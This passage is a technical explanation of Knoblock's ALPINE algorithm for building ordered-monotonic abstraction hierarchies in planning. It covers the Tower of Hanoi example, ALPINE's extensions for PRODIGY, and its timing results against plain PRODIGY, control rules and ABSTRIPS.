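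Knoblock states the corresponding lemma for any literal l. Strictly, l has to be a goal or a precondition of an operator with a relevant effect, because Restriction 2 doesn't constrain plans for other literals. This narrower lemma is enough for the theorem. Every step in a justified abstract plan contributes to the goal and so has a relevant effect, so the planner only inserts steps for literals that meet this condition.

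The definition of relevant effects uses only the goal and the operators, so Fink prefers to call these hierarchies "goal-specific" rather than "problem-specific", which is Knoblock's term. Two problems with the same goal but different initial states have the same constraints, so a hierarchy computed for one is also valid for the other.

According to Knoblock, the general constraints often force everything onto one level in domains where the problem-specific ones give a useful hierarchy. But Restriction 2 is still cautious. On the trip to room 3, where treating the doors as details works well in practice, it leaves only one level. The robot needs an open door A to enter room 2 from room 1, so

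Level(robot in room 2) ≥ Level(door A open).

One of the operators for opening door A starts from room 2, so

Level(door A open) ≥ Level(robot in room 2).

On this trip, a robot already in room 2 has no reason to open door A. The definition still counts the door-opening operator, because it could in principle satisfy a precondition that the door be open. Separating doors from locations here requires ALPINE's additional rules, which drop constraints its planner does not need.

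### From constraints to a hierarchy

Any assignment of numbers that satisfies the constraints is safe, but one with many levels is preferable. Knoblock's procedure finds an assignment in four steps.

1. Build a constraint graph from the operators.
2. Find its strongly connected components.
3. Form a reduced graph with one node for each component.
4. Sort the reduced graph topologically to obtain the levels.

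The constraint graph has a node for each literal and a directed edge for each constraint. An edge from A to B means that A cannot be on a lower level than B. A literal shares its node with its negation, because no operator can change one without changing the other.

To enforce Restriction 1, the program picks any one effect of each operator, adds edges in both directions between that effect and each of the operator's other effects, and adds an edge from it to each precondition. Only the chosen effect needs edges to the preconditions, since the other effects can reach them through it. For an operator with ten effects and ten preconditions, this takes 28 edges, whereas connecting every effect directly to every other effect and every precondition would take 190.

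For Restriction 2, the program starts with a goal literal and finds every operator that has it among its effects. For each of these operators, it adds edges from the literal to the operator's other effects and its preconditions. These edges run in one direction only, which allows a side effect to be at a lower level than the literal. The program then treats the preconditions as goals and repeats the process. It marks each literal it has dealt with, so it handles each one only once and must eventually stop.

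A *strongly connected component* is a set of nodes in which a path of edges leads from each node to every other. If paths lead from A to B and back, neither can be below the other, so they must share a level. The program finds the components with depth-first search, a standard method that follows each path as far as it goes before turning back.

The reduced graph keeps an edge between two components wherever the original graph had one between their literals. It can't contain a cycle, because the components on a cycle could all reach each other and would have been combined into one.

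A topological sort then orders the components from top to bottom so that every edge points downwards. One way is to repeatedly remove a component with no incoming edges from the graph and place it below those already removed. Each component becomes one level, with level 0 at the bottom.

Sometimes several orders are possible. In the corridor with switches in rooms 2 and 5, each switch is its own component and the five positions form another. Both switches must be above the positions, but no edge connects the two switches, so either can be at the top. The constraints also allow both switches on one level, as in the example by Fink and Yang. All these hierarchies are ordered monotonic, although one may work better than another. ALPINE has separate heuristics for choosing between orders.

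### What the computation costs

For the general version, let l now stand for the length of the encoding, the total number of preconditions and effects in all the operators. The program reads each of these once to build the graph, which takes O(l) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to l. An earlier version of the algorithm, in Knoblock's *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* (1990), took O(l²) time, and Charles Elkan later pointed out how to make it linear.

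The remaining steps take time O(max(e, v)), where e is the number of edges and v is the number of nodes. Neither number grows faster than l, so the whole computation takes time O(l).

The problem-specific version takes time O(n·o·l), where

- n is the number of different literals in the graph;
- o is the largest number of operators relevant to achieving any one literal;
- l is the largest number of preconditions and effects in any one relevant operator, not the total over all operators.

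In the worst case, the program visits every literal, checks o operators for each, and reads l preconditions and effects in each operator, so its running time is bounded by the number of literals times o times l. The number of edges it adds can't exceed this product either, so the later steps do not increase the bound.

Knoblock considers the time to compute a hierarchy insignificant next to the time to solve the problem. The first is polynomial in the size of the problem description, while the second can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. This makes it practical to compute a new hierarchy for each problem.

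### The levels of the Tower of Hanoi

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, all the disks start on peg 1 and must end on peg 3. Nine literals describe their positions. L1, L2 and L3 mean that the large disk is on peg 1, 2 or 3, and M1 to M3 and S1 to S3 mean the same for the medium and small disks.

There is an operator for moving each disk from each peg to each other peg, which makes 18 in all. The operator that moves the large disk from peg 1 to peg 3 is

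| Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1; not M1; not S1; not M3; not S3 | L1 | L3 |

The large disk must be on peg 1, and neither smaller disk may be on the peg the large disk leaves or the peg it moves to, so both smaller disks must be on peg 2.

Suppose the program builds the general constraint graph and picks L3 as the effect to connect. It adds L3 → L1 and L1 → L3, because the two effects must share a level. The preconditions give L3 → M1, L3 → S1, L3 → M3 and L3 → S3. The precondition L1 would give L3 → L1 again. The negations make no difference, since "not M1" shares a node with M1.

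The other five operators for the large disk produce edges of the same kind. An operator for the medium disk, such as the move from peg 1 to peg 2, requires that M1 be true and that S1 and S2 be false. It connects M1 and M2 in both directions and adds edges from M2 to S1 and S2. The small disk can always move, so its operators connect only its own three literals.

If the program always picks the added literal, the finished graph has 45 edges. Of these, 18 connect literals about the same disk, and the other 27 run from a larger disk's literals to a smaller disk's. No edge runs from a smaller disk's literals to a larger disk's because no move requires a larger disk to be in a particular place.

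The strongly connected components follow directly:

- {L1, L2, L3}
- {M1, M2, M3}
- {S1, S2, S3}

Within each set, every literal can reach the others. No path leads back from a smaller disk's literals to a larger disk's, so the sets stay separate.

The reduced graph has three nodes, with edges from large to medium, from large to small and from medium to small. Only one order satisfies all three edges: the large disk on level 2, the medium disk on level 1 and the small disk on level 0. If the small disk were on a higher level than the medium disk, refinement could require moving the small disk out of the medium disk's way, which would change a higher-level literal.

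The computation is small. Each operator for the large disk has seven preconditions and effects combined, each one for the medium disk has five, and each one for the small disk has three. With six operators per disk, the encoding has a length of 6 × (7 + 5 + 3), or 90. For the problem-specific version, n·o·l is 252, given nine literals (n), at most four operators that change any one literal (o), and at most seven preconditions and effects per operator (l).

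Both versions give three levels for this problem. If only the two smaller disks are involved, the problem-specific version produces two levels, because its backward search from the goal never reaches a literal about the large disk. The general version still produces three, although the top level contributes nothing to the solution. A puzzle with n disks gives n levels.

This result depends on having a separate operator for each disk. An encoding that uses a single operator for moving any disk hides the differences between the disks, and the basic algorithm finds no useful levels.

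### From one move to seven

The planner can now solve the puzzle level by level, starting with the most abstract. Each column of the table is a complete plan for one level, with its steps listed from top to bottom.

| Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| | | small disk, peg 1 to 3 |
| | medium disk, peg 1 to 2 | medium disk, peg 1 to 2 |
| | | small disk, peg 3 to 2 |
| large disk, peg 1 to 3 | large disk, peg 1 to 3 | large disk, peg 1 to 3 |
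| | | small disk, peg 2 to 1 |
| | medium disk, peg 2 to 3 | medium disk, peg 2 to 3 |
| | | small disk, peg 1 to 3 |

At level 2, moving the large disk from peg 1 to peg 3 solves the problem. Level 1 adds the two moves of the medium disk described earlier. These moves change only the medium disk's literals and leave the large disk's move unchanged.

At level 0, the planner has to keep the small disk out of the way of each of the three moves:

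- Before the medium disk moves from peg 1 to peg 2, the small disk goes to peg 3.
- Before the large disk moves from peg 1 to peg 3, the small disk joins the medium disk on peg 2.
- Before the medium disk moves from peg 2 to peg 3, the small disk goes to peg 1.
- At the end, the small disk moves to peg 3, as the goal requires.

These four steps change only the small disk's literals. Counting the starting position, the large disk's pegs in the seven-move plan are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. Without repetitions, this is 1, 3, the same sequence as in the one-move plan. The medium disk's pegs are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, which reduces to 1, 2, 3, the same sequence as at level 1. The inserted steps delay the larger disks' moves but never add to them or undo them.

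At each refinement, the planner inserts one move before each existing step and one at the end, so a plan with m steps grows to 2m + 1. The successive plans have 1, 3 and 7 moves, and a fourth disk would bring the total to 15.

The levels divide the search into seven subproblems of one move each, with one at level 2, two at level 1 and four at level 0. In each subproblem, the disk can go to either of two pegs, so the planner considers at most 14 moves. Without levels, up to three moves are legal at each point, which gives as many as 3⁷, or 2,187, sequences of seven moves. According to Knoblock, the puzzle is one case where the levels reduce the search from exponential to linear. He also cites a study by Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald showing that dividing the puzzle this way gives the shortest solution with the least work.

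The shortest solution depends on starting from the shortest abstract plan. At level 2, the planner could instead move the large disk from peg 1 to peg 2 and then from peg 2 to peg 3. This plan is also justified, because the first move puts the disk where the second move starts. Its shortest refinement at level 1 has five moves, including three of the medium disk, and level 0 adds at least six moves of the small disk, for a total of 11. Even in this longer solution, the steps inserted at a lower level never move a larger disk, so the large disk makes only the two moves chosen at level 2 and the medium disk makes only the three chosen at level 1.

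## What did ALPINE add to the basic algorithm?

On the robot's trip to room 3, the basic constraints put the doors and the robot's location on the same level, even though treating the doors as details works well there. The constraints account for every step that a planner might insert. ALPINE worked with only one planner, PRODIGY, and Knoblock could show that PRODIGY would never insert some of those steps, so ALPINE leaves out the constraints that guard against them.

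This is legitimate because ordered monotonicity has to hold only for the refinements of an abstract plan that the planner can produce. If it can produce only some of them, more hierarchies qualify. For the same reason, ALPINE can ignore PRODIGY's control rules, which a designer may add to guide the planner's choices. These rules only narrow the search, so a hierarchy that satisfies ordered monotonicity without them also satisfies it with them.

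Knoblock explains the additions with an extended version of the STRIPS robot domain. The robot can carry objects as well as push them, and doors can be locked, so the robot may have to fetch a key before it can go through.

### Types of literal

The basic algorithm works with a separate operator for each combination of rooms and doors. PRODIGY's operators contain variables instead, so a single operator covers pushing any box through any door, from room y to room x:

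| Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| door connects rooms x and y; door open; box next to door; robot next to box; box pushable; box in room y | robot in room y; box in room y | robot in room x; box in room x |

This operator does not mention particular rooms, so ALPINE cannot give "the robot is in room 1" and "the robot is in room 2" separate nodes in the constraint graph. Instead, it gives each type of literal a node. A literal's type depends on its predicate and the kinds of object the predicate applies to, which ALPINE looks up in a type hierarchy supplied by the designer. "Robot in room" and "box in room" share a predicate, but a robot and a box are different kinds of object, so the literals have separate nodes and can go on different levels.

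If ALPINE distinguished literals only by predicate, the Tower of Hanoi would have no useful levels, because a single predicate, "on", describes the positions of all the disks. ALPINE also distinguishes literals by type, but all boxes share one node, so this version cannot treat one box's location as more important than another's.

### Using an operator only for its purpose

The operator for pushing a box through a door moves both the box and the robot, but its purpose is to move the box. The box's new location is the operator's *primary effect*, and the robot's new location is a *side effect*. PRODIGY uses an operator to achieve a literal only if that literal is one of the operator's primary effects, so it never pushes a box through a door in order to move the robot.

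Fink (2002) gives the example of lighting a fireplace. The main effect is to heat the house, and someone who has lamps would not light a fire just to see. But in a dark house without lamps, a planner under this restriction could not use the fireplace for light and would miss the only solution.

Planners use the restriction despite this risk because it leaves fewer operators to consider at each step. Yang and colleagues report that without it, AbTweak could not solve many trivial problems. In PRODIGY, the designer has to mark the primary effects, although *Automatically Selecting and Using Primary Effects in Planning* (Fink and Yang, 1997) addresses how to select them automatically.

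For ALPINE, the restriction removes a cycle from the constraint graph. Suppose the goal is to move a box to another room. Pushing the box also moves the robot, so

Level(box in room) ≥ Level(robot in room).

The robot may first have to walk to the room where the box is, so its own location can become something the planner has to achieve. The basic algorithm then considers every operator that brings the robot into a room, including the push operator. Since pushing also moves a box, the algorithm adds

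Level(robot in room) ≥ Level(box in room),

and the two locations have to share a level. ALPINE considers only operators whose primary effect is to bring the robot into a room, such as walking through a door. The second constraint disappears, and the boxes can go on a higher level than the robot.

The first constraint remains because ALPINE still accounts for an operator's side effects when it considers the operator for its purpose. If the robot's location were on the higher level, a push inserted later to move a box would change that location.

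### Preconditions that never become subgoals

A precondition becomes a *subgoal* when the planner has to insert steps to achieve it. The basic algorithm assumes that any precondition can become a subgoal, so it adds a constraint for each one. In three cases, ALPINE can show that PRODIGY will never have to achieve the precondition by changing something on a higher level, so it leaves out the constraint.

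The simplest is a *static* precondition, such as a connection between two rooms, which no operator can change.

ALPINE also omits the constraint when the precondition is the negation of the literal that the operator is meant to achieve. For example, opening a door requires the door to be closed. If it is not closed, it is already open, so PRODIGY does not need to open it. If the operator can also achieve another goal, ALPINE separately adds any constraint needed for that goal.

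This argument works only if the planner can tell whether the door is already open when it considers opening it. According to Fink's *Prodigy search*, the General Problem Solver reasoned both backward from the goal and forward from the initial state, so it could compare its current state with the goal. Later planners gradually gave up forward reasoning. A planner that reasons only backward from the goal has no current state to check, so it might add a step to open a door that is already open.

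The remaining case is a precondition that two operators share. Suppose the planner inserts an operator α to achieve a literal e for a later operator β, and both α and β require p. Then there are two possibilities:

- If p is on a higher level than e, the planner has already made sure that p holds for β. It therefore also holds when the planner inserts α just before β.
- If p is on the same level as e or a lower one, the constraint Level(e) ≥ Level(p) holds anyway.

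In either case, ALPINE can omit the constraint.

This rule separates the doors from the robot's location on the trip to room 3. The basic algorithm kept them on the same level because the robot must be in one of the two rooms a door connects before it can open that door. On this trip, though, the robot opens the door only to walk through it, which also requires being in one of those rooms, so ALPINE drops the constraint and the doors can go on a lower level.

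The rule does not separate the doors from the robot's location when the robot has to close door B and return to room 1. Closing the door is now a goal, and the only other goal is for the robot to be in room 1, which is not next to door B. The constraint therefore remains, and both are on the same level.

ALPINE does this analysis once for each domain, checking each literal in the context of each operator. It then looks up the results when it receives a problem. When it drops the constraint for a precondition, it still examines the operators that could achieve that precondition, since the planner may have to achieve it for another step.

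PRODIGY's language also includes features that the basic algorithm does not cover, and ALPINE handles these cautiously. If an operator requires either of two conditions, ALPINE treats it as requiring both. If an effect occurs only in certain states, ALPINE treats it as always occurring. This can add unnecessary constraints, and so produce fewer levels, but it never omits a necessary constraint.

### Adding the conditions that others imply

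The test for shared preconditions finds only those that both operators list. The operator for pushing a box through a door requires the robot to be next to the box and the box to be in room y. The robot must therefore be in room y too, but the operator does not list that condition.

ALPINE gets the missing information from *axioms*, statements supplied by the designer that hold in every state of the domain. The axioms for the robot domain include these:

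- If a door is open, it is unlocked.
- If a door is not open, it is closed.
- If two boxes are next to each other, they are in the same room.
- If the robot is next to a box, they are in the same room.

ALPINE needs the second of these because "door open" and "door closed" are separate predicates in this domain. Without the axiom, it could not treat one as the negation of the other.

ALPINE also uses the axioms to *augment* goals and preconditions. If a goal or precondition P implies Q, ALPINE replaces P with "P and Q". As long as the axiom is true, every state that satisfies P already satisfies Q, so adding Q doesn't make the problem harder.

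For the push operator, ALPINE first matches the precondition "door open" with the first axiom and adds "door unlocked". It then matches "robot next to box" with the last axiom, which implies that the box and the robot are in the same room. The operator already requires the box to be in room y, so that room must be y, and ALPINE adds only "robot in room y".

The augmented operator has the original six preconditions and these two new ones, and its effects have not changed. ALPINE can now show that opening the door for the push will not disturb a higher level:

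| Opening the door requires | Why this does not disturb a higher level |
|---|---|
| door closed | otherwise the door would already be open |
| door unlocked | the push requires this too |
| robot in a room next to the door | the push requires the robot to be in room y |
| robot next to the door | the robot only has to cross the room |

Without the two new preconditions, ALPINE would have to assume that opening the door might first require unlocking it or bringing the robot from another room.

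Suppose the box and the robot are in room y, and the door to room x is closed but unlocked. The abstract plan contains only the push into room x. When the planner adds detail, the robot walks to the door, opens it, returns to the box, pushes it to the door and pushes it through. None of the inserted steps changes which room the robot or the box is in, or whether the door is locked. If the door were locked, the planner would detect this at the higher level, where the augmented push operator requires it to be unlocked.

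### Putting two boxes side by side

Augmenting a goal can also make a new level possible. In Knoblock's example, the goal is for box A to be in room 2 and next to box B. ALPINE applies the axiom that boxes next to each other are in the same room, so it adds "box B in room 2" to the goal.

Suppose box A starts in room 1 and box B in room 3. If the higher level contained only the rooms the boxes are in, the abstract plan for the original goal would have one step, pushing box A into room 2. To put the boxes next to each other, the planner would then have to fetch box B from room 3, changing a literal from the higher level. Without the augmentation, ALPINE avoids this by putting "box next to box" and "box in room" on the same level.

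With the augmented goal, the abstract plan has to bring both boxes into room 2. Adding the detail then only requires pushing one box across the room to the other. ALPINE can leave out the constraint between the two kinds of literal because the goal already ensures that both boxes end up in room 2. The planner first solves the easier problem of getting the boxes into the same room, so it doesn't waste effort putting them side by side in a room that one of them has to leave.

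Knoblock gives a larger problem in which box a has to end up next to box d and in room 4, and box b in room 3. ALPINE adds the goal that box d be in room 4 and produces three levels:

- Level 2 contains the rooms the boxes are in.
- Level 1 contains the locations of the robot and the keys, what the robot is holding, whether doors are locked, and whether boxes are next to each other or to doors.
- Level 0 contains whether doors are open, and what the robot is standing next to.

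Whether a door is locked stays on the same level as the robot's location because the robot may have to go to another room for the key. Whether an unlocked door is open can go on the level below, since the robot can open it without changing rooms.

### Choosing among valid orders

Where the constraints allow more than one order of levels, ALPINE chooses between them with four rules:

1. *Put static literals at the top.* No operator can change them, so they are safe on any level. If a plan depends on a static literal that is false, the planner should find out before it does more work.
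2. *Put goal literals as high as the constraints allow.* Some goals are impossible to achieve, and the planner should discover this early too.
3. *Merge levels that contain only plain literals, if they can be next to each other.* Plain literals are those to which none of the special categories in these rules applies. Each additional level adds some work to refinement, and these levels usually involve little search.
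4. *Put binding literals as low as possible, and merge them with any plain literals directly below.* A binding literal supplies possible values for an operator's variables, but it is not a primary effect of any operator, so the planner cannot set out to make it true.

Binding literals play a large part in Knoblock's machine-shop domain, where the planner decides how to drill, polish and paint parts and assigns the work to machines and times. Choosing a machine and a time may involve trying many combinations, so the planner does this only after it has settled which operations each part needs and in what order.

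ALPINE also keeps *recursive* literals apart from nonrecursive ones. A literal is recursive if the planner may first have to achieve another literal of the same type, as when the robot has to reach room 2 before it can reach room 3. Knoblock found that most of the search took place on levels with goal literals or recursive literals, so he kept minor details out of those levels.

None of the rules can break the guarantee, because ALPINE uses them only to choose among orders that satisfy the constraints. Merging two neighbouring levels is safe because every constraint allows its two literals to share a level.

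### When another planner uses the levels

The basic constraints protect the abstract plan with any planner whose plans fit the definition of refinement, but ALPINE's levels protect it only if the planner follows the same restrictions as PRODIGY.

Suppose a different planner uses ALPINE's levels but can use an operator for its side effects. All the doors are open, the robot and box A are in room 1, and box B is in room 2. The goal is to have both boxes in room 2 and the robot in room 3. ALPINE puts the boxes on a higher level than the robot, so the abstract plan has one step, pushing box A into room 2.

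This leaves the robot in room 2. PRODIGY inserts a walk into room 3, which completes the plan without moving a box. The other planner may push box B into room 3, because this also brings the robot there. Box B is then in the wrong room, so the planner has to push it back, which returns the robot to room 2, and then make the robot walk to room 3. The final plan works, but the two inserted pushes have changed the location of box B, a literal on the higher level. Both planners use the same operators and levels, but only the second violates ordered monotonicity.

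Restricting a planner to primary effects can cause a different problem if the levels are in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues give an example with rooms 4, 5 and 6 in a row. The robot is in room 4 and has to bring a box there from room 6. The robot's location is on a higher level than the box's.

At the higher level, the planner ignores the requirement that the box be in the room from which the robot pushes it, so it can plan for the robot to walk into room 5 and push the box from there into room 4. At the next level, the requirement applies, but the box is still in room 6. The robot has to go there and push it into room 5, so it leaves room 5 and arrives there a second time. This breaks the link in the abstract plan between the robot's first arrival in room 5 and the final push, and AbTweak rejects the refinement.

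A suitable abstract plan would include the push from room 6 into room 5. But at the higher level, the push's only purpose would be to bring the robot into room 5, and the planner may not use a push for that side effect. Yang and colleagues found that no other abstract plan works either, and AbTweak never finds a solution.

They prove that this cannot happen if, for every operator, each primary effect is on at least as high a level as each side effect. AbTweak can then still solve any problem that TWEAK, its counterpart without levels, can solve using only primary effects. ALPINE's constraints ensure this order for every primary effect that PRODIGY may have to achieve, because they never allow another effect of the same operator on a higher level.

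The test for shared preconditions also depends on the planner. When ALPINE allows the doors to go below the robot's location, it relies on the planner to open each door from the room the robot is already in. If the planner opened a door from the other side, it would have to move the robot there first, which would change a higher-level literal.

### When an axiom is false

Knoblock counts the types, primary effects and axioms as part of the domain definition. Someone still has to write them, and a false axiom can cause two kinds of error.

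If ALPINE uses a false axiom to augment a goal, it may add a condition that the goal did not require. For example, if two boxes could touch through an open doorway, the axiom that neighbouring boxes are in the same room would be false, and the planner would bring both boxes into one room unnecessarily. If one of the boxes could not be moved, the planner would wrongly conclude that the problem had no solution. The abstract plan would still be protected, but it would be a plan for the goal with the added condition.

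If ALPINE uses a false axiom to leave out a constraint, the protection can fail. One of Knoblock's own axioms is false if taken literally. It states that if the robot is not holding an object, its arm is empty, and Knoblock specifies that his axioms apply to every object. But when the robot is carrying a box, it is not holding the key, and its arm is still full.

Picking up the key requires an empty arm. Under the axiom, "arm empty" is the negation of "holding the key", so ALPINE could infer that the planner would never have to empty the arm first. But a robot holding a box has to put it down before picking up the key. If "arm empty" were on a higher level than "holding the key", putting down the box would change a higher-level literal. In Knoblock's hierarchy for the three-box problem, the two literals are on the same level, so the error has no effect there.

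## Did ALPINE's hierarchies make planning faster?

Protecting an abstract plan is useful mainly because it should save search. Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, worked out how much search a hierarchy can save and under what assumptions. He also timed planning with ALPINE's hierarchies on 700 random problems in three domains. In two, the hierarchies saved a lot of time on the longer problems. In the third, they gave shorter plans but no significant saving in time.

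### Why search can fall from exponential to linear

Suppose a planner can choose among b actions at each step and the shortest plan has n steps. Without abstraction levels, it may have to examine bⁿ sequences. With three actions and 16 steps, there are 3¹⁶, or 43,046,721, sequences.

Now add one abstract level, at which the plan has k steps. The planner first finds the abstract plan and then solves k subproblems, each n/k steps long, to fill in the detail. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, repeat Knoblock's derivation and choose k so that the abstract problem and the subproblems all have the same length. This makes k the square root of n, and the number of sequences is

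(k + 1) · bᵏ, where k = √n.

For the 16-step plan, k is 4. The planner has five problems to solve, each with 3⁴ = 81 sequences. That makes 405 sequences in all.

More levels reduce the work further. Suppose each level doubles the length of the plan, giving plans of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Finding the top plan is one two-step problem. Each of its two steps leads to a two-step subproblem on the next level, and the levels below add four and eight more. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 subproblems with 3² = 9 sequences each, so the planner has at most 135 sequences to examine.

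If each level makes the plan k times as long, the total number of sequences is

(n − 1)/(k − 1) · bᵏ.

Since b and k stay the same as plans get longer, the work grows in proportion to n.

### What the analysis assumes

Montgomery and Durfee list the five assumptions behind Knoblock's result:

- The number of levels is the logarithm of the plan's length to base k, so longer problems have more levels.
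- Each level's plan is k times as long as the plan above it.
- All the subproblems are the same size.
- The planner finds the shortest solution, or at least one that is longer by no more than a constant factor.
- The planner backtracks only within a subproblem, never to another subproblem or to a higher level.

The assumption about the number of levels makes a large difference. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, compare hierarchies that gain levels as plans get longer with hierarchies that have a fixed number. With a fixed number, the subproblems themselves get longer, so the search still grows exponentially, though much more slowly than without levels. With three actions at each step, the numbers of sequences are:

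| Steps in the plan | No levels | Two levels | Each level doubles the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43,046,721 | 405 | 135 |
| 64 | about 3 × 10³⁰ | 59,049 | 567 |
| 256 | about 10¹²² | 731,794,257 | 2,295 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk adds a level and roughly doubles the plan's length, as in the last column. The robot domain is more like the "two levels" column, because ALPINE sorts literals there by type and a longer plan doesn't create new types. A longer problem with the same kinds of goal therefore gets the same number of levels, so the linear result does not apply.

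The subproblems must also be independent. If two of the two-step subproblems interfere, the planner has to solve them together and search 81 four-step sequences instead of two sets of 9.

Ordered monotonicity helps keep the subproblems small. As Bacchus and Yang explain, a step that undoes a higher-level condition may require further steps to restore it, which makes the subproblem longer. An ordered monotonic hierarchy prevents steps from undoing these conditions. But subproblems on the same level can still interfere with each other, and the planner may still have to backtrack to a higher level.

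According to Montgomery and Durfee, the Tower of Hanoi meets all five assumptions. They timed puzzles of increasing size and found that the time grew exponentially without abstraction levels, but in proportion to solution length with them. Knoblock (1993), in *Empirical Results*, also showed this reduction from exponential to linear.

The analysis counts every sequence that a planner might examine, but few planners examine them all. PRODIGY searches depth-first, following one line of choices until it finds a plan or has to back up. If it rarely has to back up, levels can save little work. In *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, Knoblock found that levels reduced search exponentially with breadth-first search, which covers the whole space. The reduction was smaller with depth-first search and depended on how much backtracking the problem required.

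### The robot domain

Knoblock tested ALPINE on 250 random problems in the extended robot domain, which has keys and locked doors. Steven Minton had used 100 of them in earlier experiments with PRODIGY. Those 100 were easy even without levels, because PRODIGY now had information about primary effects, so Knoblock added 150 much harder ones. He ran each problem with plain PRODIGY, with ALPINE's levels, and with hand-written control rules, limiting each run to 600 seconds of processor time.

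Of the 250 problems, 206 had a solution. With ALPINE's levels, PRODIGY solved each of these in less than 200 seconds. Plain PRODIGY and PRODIGY with the hand-written rules both failed to solve some of them within 600 seconds. Plain PRODIGY's total time was more than three times that of PRODIGY with ALPINE's levels. The true gap is larger, because each problem that plain PRODIGY failed to solve added only 600 seconds to its total.

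The choice of time limit can change the result of this kind of comparison, so Knoblock plotted the total time for every limit up to 600 seconds. Each curve rises until the planner has solved all the problems, then stays flat.

Using the signed-rank test on all the solvable problems, Knoblock found no significant difference between the three configurations, despite the large difference in total time. The test compares two planners problem by problem and ranks the differences by size, so a planner that saves several minutes on a few problems can show no significant advantage if it is a second or two slower on many others. Plain PRODIGY did better on the smaller problems, where building and using a hierarchy took more time than it saved, but the hierarchies helped on the larger ones.

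For problems with solutions of 40 steps or more, PRODIGY was significantly faster with ALPINE's levels than without them. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally fast, was 0.000 to three decimal places. Knoblock treated values below 0.05 as significant. Even on these longer problems, PRODIGY's speed with ALPINE's levels did not differ significantly from its speed with the hand-written rules (p = 0.224).

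Knoblock doesn't explain why he chose 40 steps as the cutoff. If he chose it after seeing the results, the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, it makes sense that abstraction levels would help most on long problems, where their overhead is small compared with the search they can save.

ALPINE's levels also led to significantly shorter plans, with p-values of 0.003 against plain PRODIGY and 0.000 against the hand-written rules. PRODIGY finished more of the 44 problems that had no solution when it used the levels, and took considerably less time, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

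The three-box problem from the test set, described earlier, shows how large the gain can be. The robot has to go through at least two locked doors to solve it.

| | Plain PRODIGY | With ALPINE's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 194.6 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Nodes searched | 4,069 | 194 |
| Steps in the plan | 76 | 45 |

The hierarchy reduced the number of nodes, the points in the search that the planner examines, by a factor of 21, but it reduced the time only by a factor of 10. The time per node, including the time to build the hierarchy, about doubled. Knoblock chose this problem as an illustration, so the tenfold speedup is not an average.

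Besides adding overhead, abstraction levels can slow PRODIGY down by leading a depth-first search away from a path that would have reached a solution quickly, or by producing abstract plans that the planner cannot refine.

### The machine shop

In the machine-shop domain, where the task is to plan and schedule work on parts, ALPINE can often put different goals on different levels, so the planner has fewer orders of operations to try.

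In Knoblock's example, one part must be cylindrical, have a hole and be painted white, and another must have a smooth surface. ALPINE produced a five-level hierarchy that cut planning time from 164.7 to 7.0 seconds and the number of nodes from 5,150 to 39, without changing the plan's length. This, too, is a single problem chosen as an illustration.

The full test again used 250 random problems, including 100 from Minton's experiments, and 186 of them had a solution. As in the robot domain, the total time was lowest with ALPINE's levels, but the difference was not significant over all the solvable problems. It was significant for problems with an average solution length of at least 10 steps (p = 0.006 against plain PRODIGY and p = 0.027 against the hand-written rules). ALPINE's levels also gave shorter plans than either (p = 0.000 and p = 0.040).

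The other 64 problems had no solution, and PRODIGY was significantly faster on them with levels than without. The comparison with the hand-written rules was less clear, because rules and levels detect unsolvable problems in different ways.

A rule can sometimes show immediately that a goal is impossible. With levels, the planner has to search at least the whole of the most abstract level, but it can stop if it finds no abstract plan there. The hand-written rules quickly eliminated most of the unsolvable problems, but when no rule applied, PRODIGY had to search the full problem. By the 600-second limit, PRODIGY had used the same total time with rules as with levels, but had finished more problems with levels.

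### Hand-written and learned rules

Programs can also learn control rules for PRODIGY. Minton's PRODIGY/EBL used explanation-based learning, which analyses records of earlier searches to find general reasons why particular choices succeeded or failed. Oren Etzioni's STATIC derived rules from the operators without such records. It created a rule only if it could prove that two conditions would interact, whereas ALPINE adds a constraint whenever they might interact.

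Knoblock also compared ALPINE with PRODIGY/EBL and STATIC on the machine-shop problems. Over all the solvable problems, neither was significantly faster or slower than ALPINE. On problems with solutions longer than 10 steps, PRODIGY was significantly faster with ALPINE's levels than with the rules from PRODIGY/EBL. Knoblock reports no such result for STATIC. On the unsolvable problems, both sets of learned rules performed like the hand-written rules, and PRODIGY again finished more problems with ALPINE's levels.

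Levels and rules can also work together, since levels divide the problem into parts and rules guide the search within each part. Knoblock ran PRODIGY with both ALPINE's levels and the hand-written rules, and claimed that the combination did significantly better than any system alone on the larger solvable problems. But he gives p-values only for comparisons with systems that did not use levels, so they do not establish that adding the rules was better than using the levels alone.

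In *Integrating Abstraction and Explanation Based Learning in PRODIGY*, Knoblock, Minton and Etzioni (1991) combined abstraction levels with learned rules and reported improvements that neither could achieve alone.

### The comparison with ABSTRIPS

Knoblock also compared ALPINE's levels with those of ABSTRIPS on 200 random problems in the original STRIPS domain, of which 197 were solvable. He used PRODIGY for both and kept the 600-second limit. One of the problems was the one with five goals in which the levels from ABSTRIPS led to a plan for walking through a closed door. Its results were:

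| | Time | Nodes searched | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PRODIGY | 14.5 seconds | 259 | 25 |
| With ALPINE's levels | 10.2 seconds | 114 | 19 |
| With ABSTRIPS's levels | 83.0 seconds | 1,631 | 19 |

Over the whole set, PRODIGY was significantly slower with ABSTRIPS's levels than with ALPINE's or with none. Knoblock attributes this to ABSTRIPS's assumption that preconditions are independent.

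PRODIGY was not significantly faster with ALPINE's levels than without them. In this domain, a planner can undo most mistakes by adding steps, so plain PRODIGY needed to search only a small part of the space. The added steps made its plans longer. On the hardest problems, they were on average 50 per cent longer than the plans PRODIGY found with ALPINE's levels.

Both sets of levels gave significantly shorter plans than plain PRODIGY, and ALPINE's plans were also significantly shorter than those from ABSTRIPS's levels (p = 0.008). Knoblock's graph of plan lengths covers only the 153 problems that PRODIGY solved in all three configurations, so it leaves out problems that were too hard for at least one of them.

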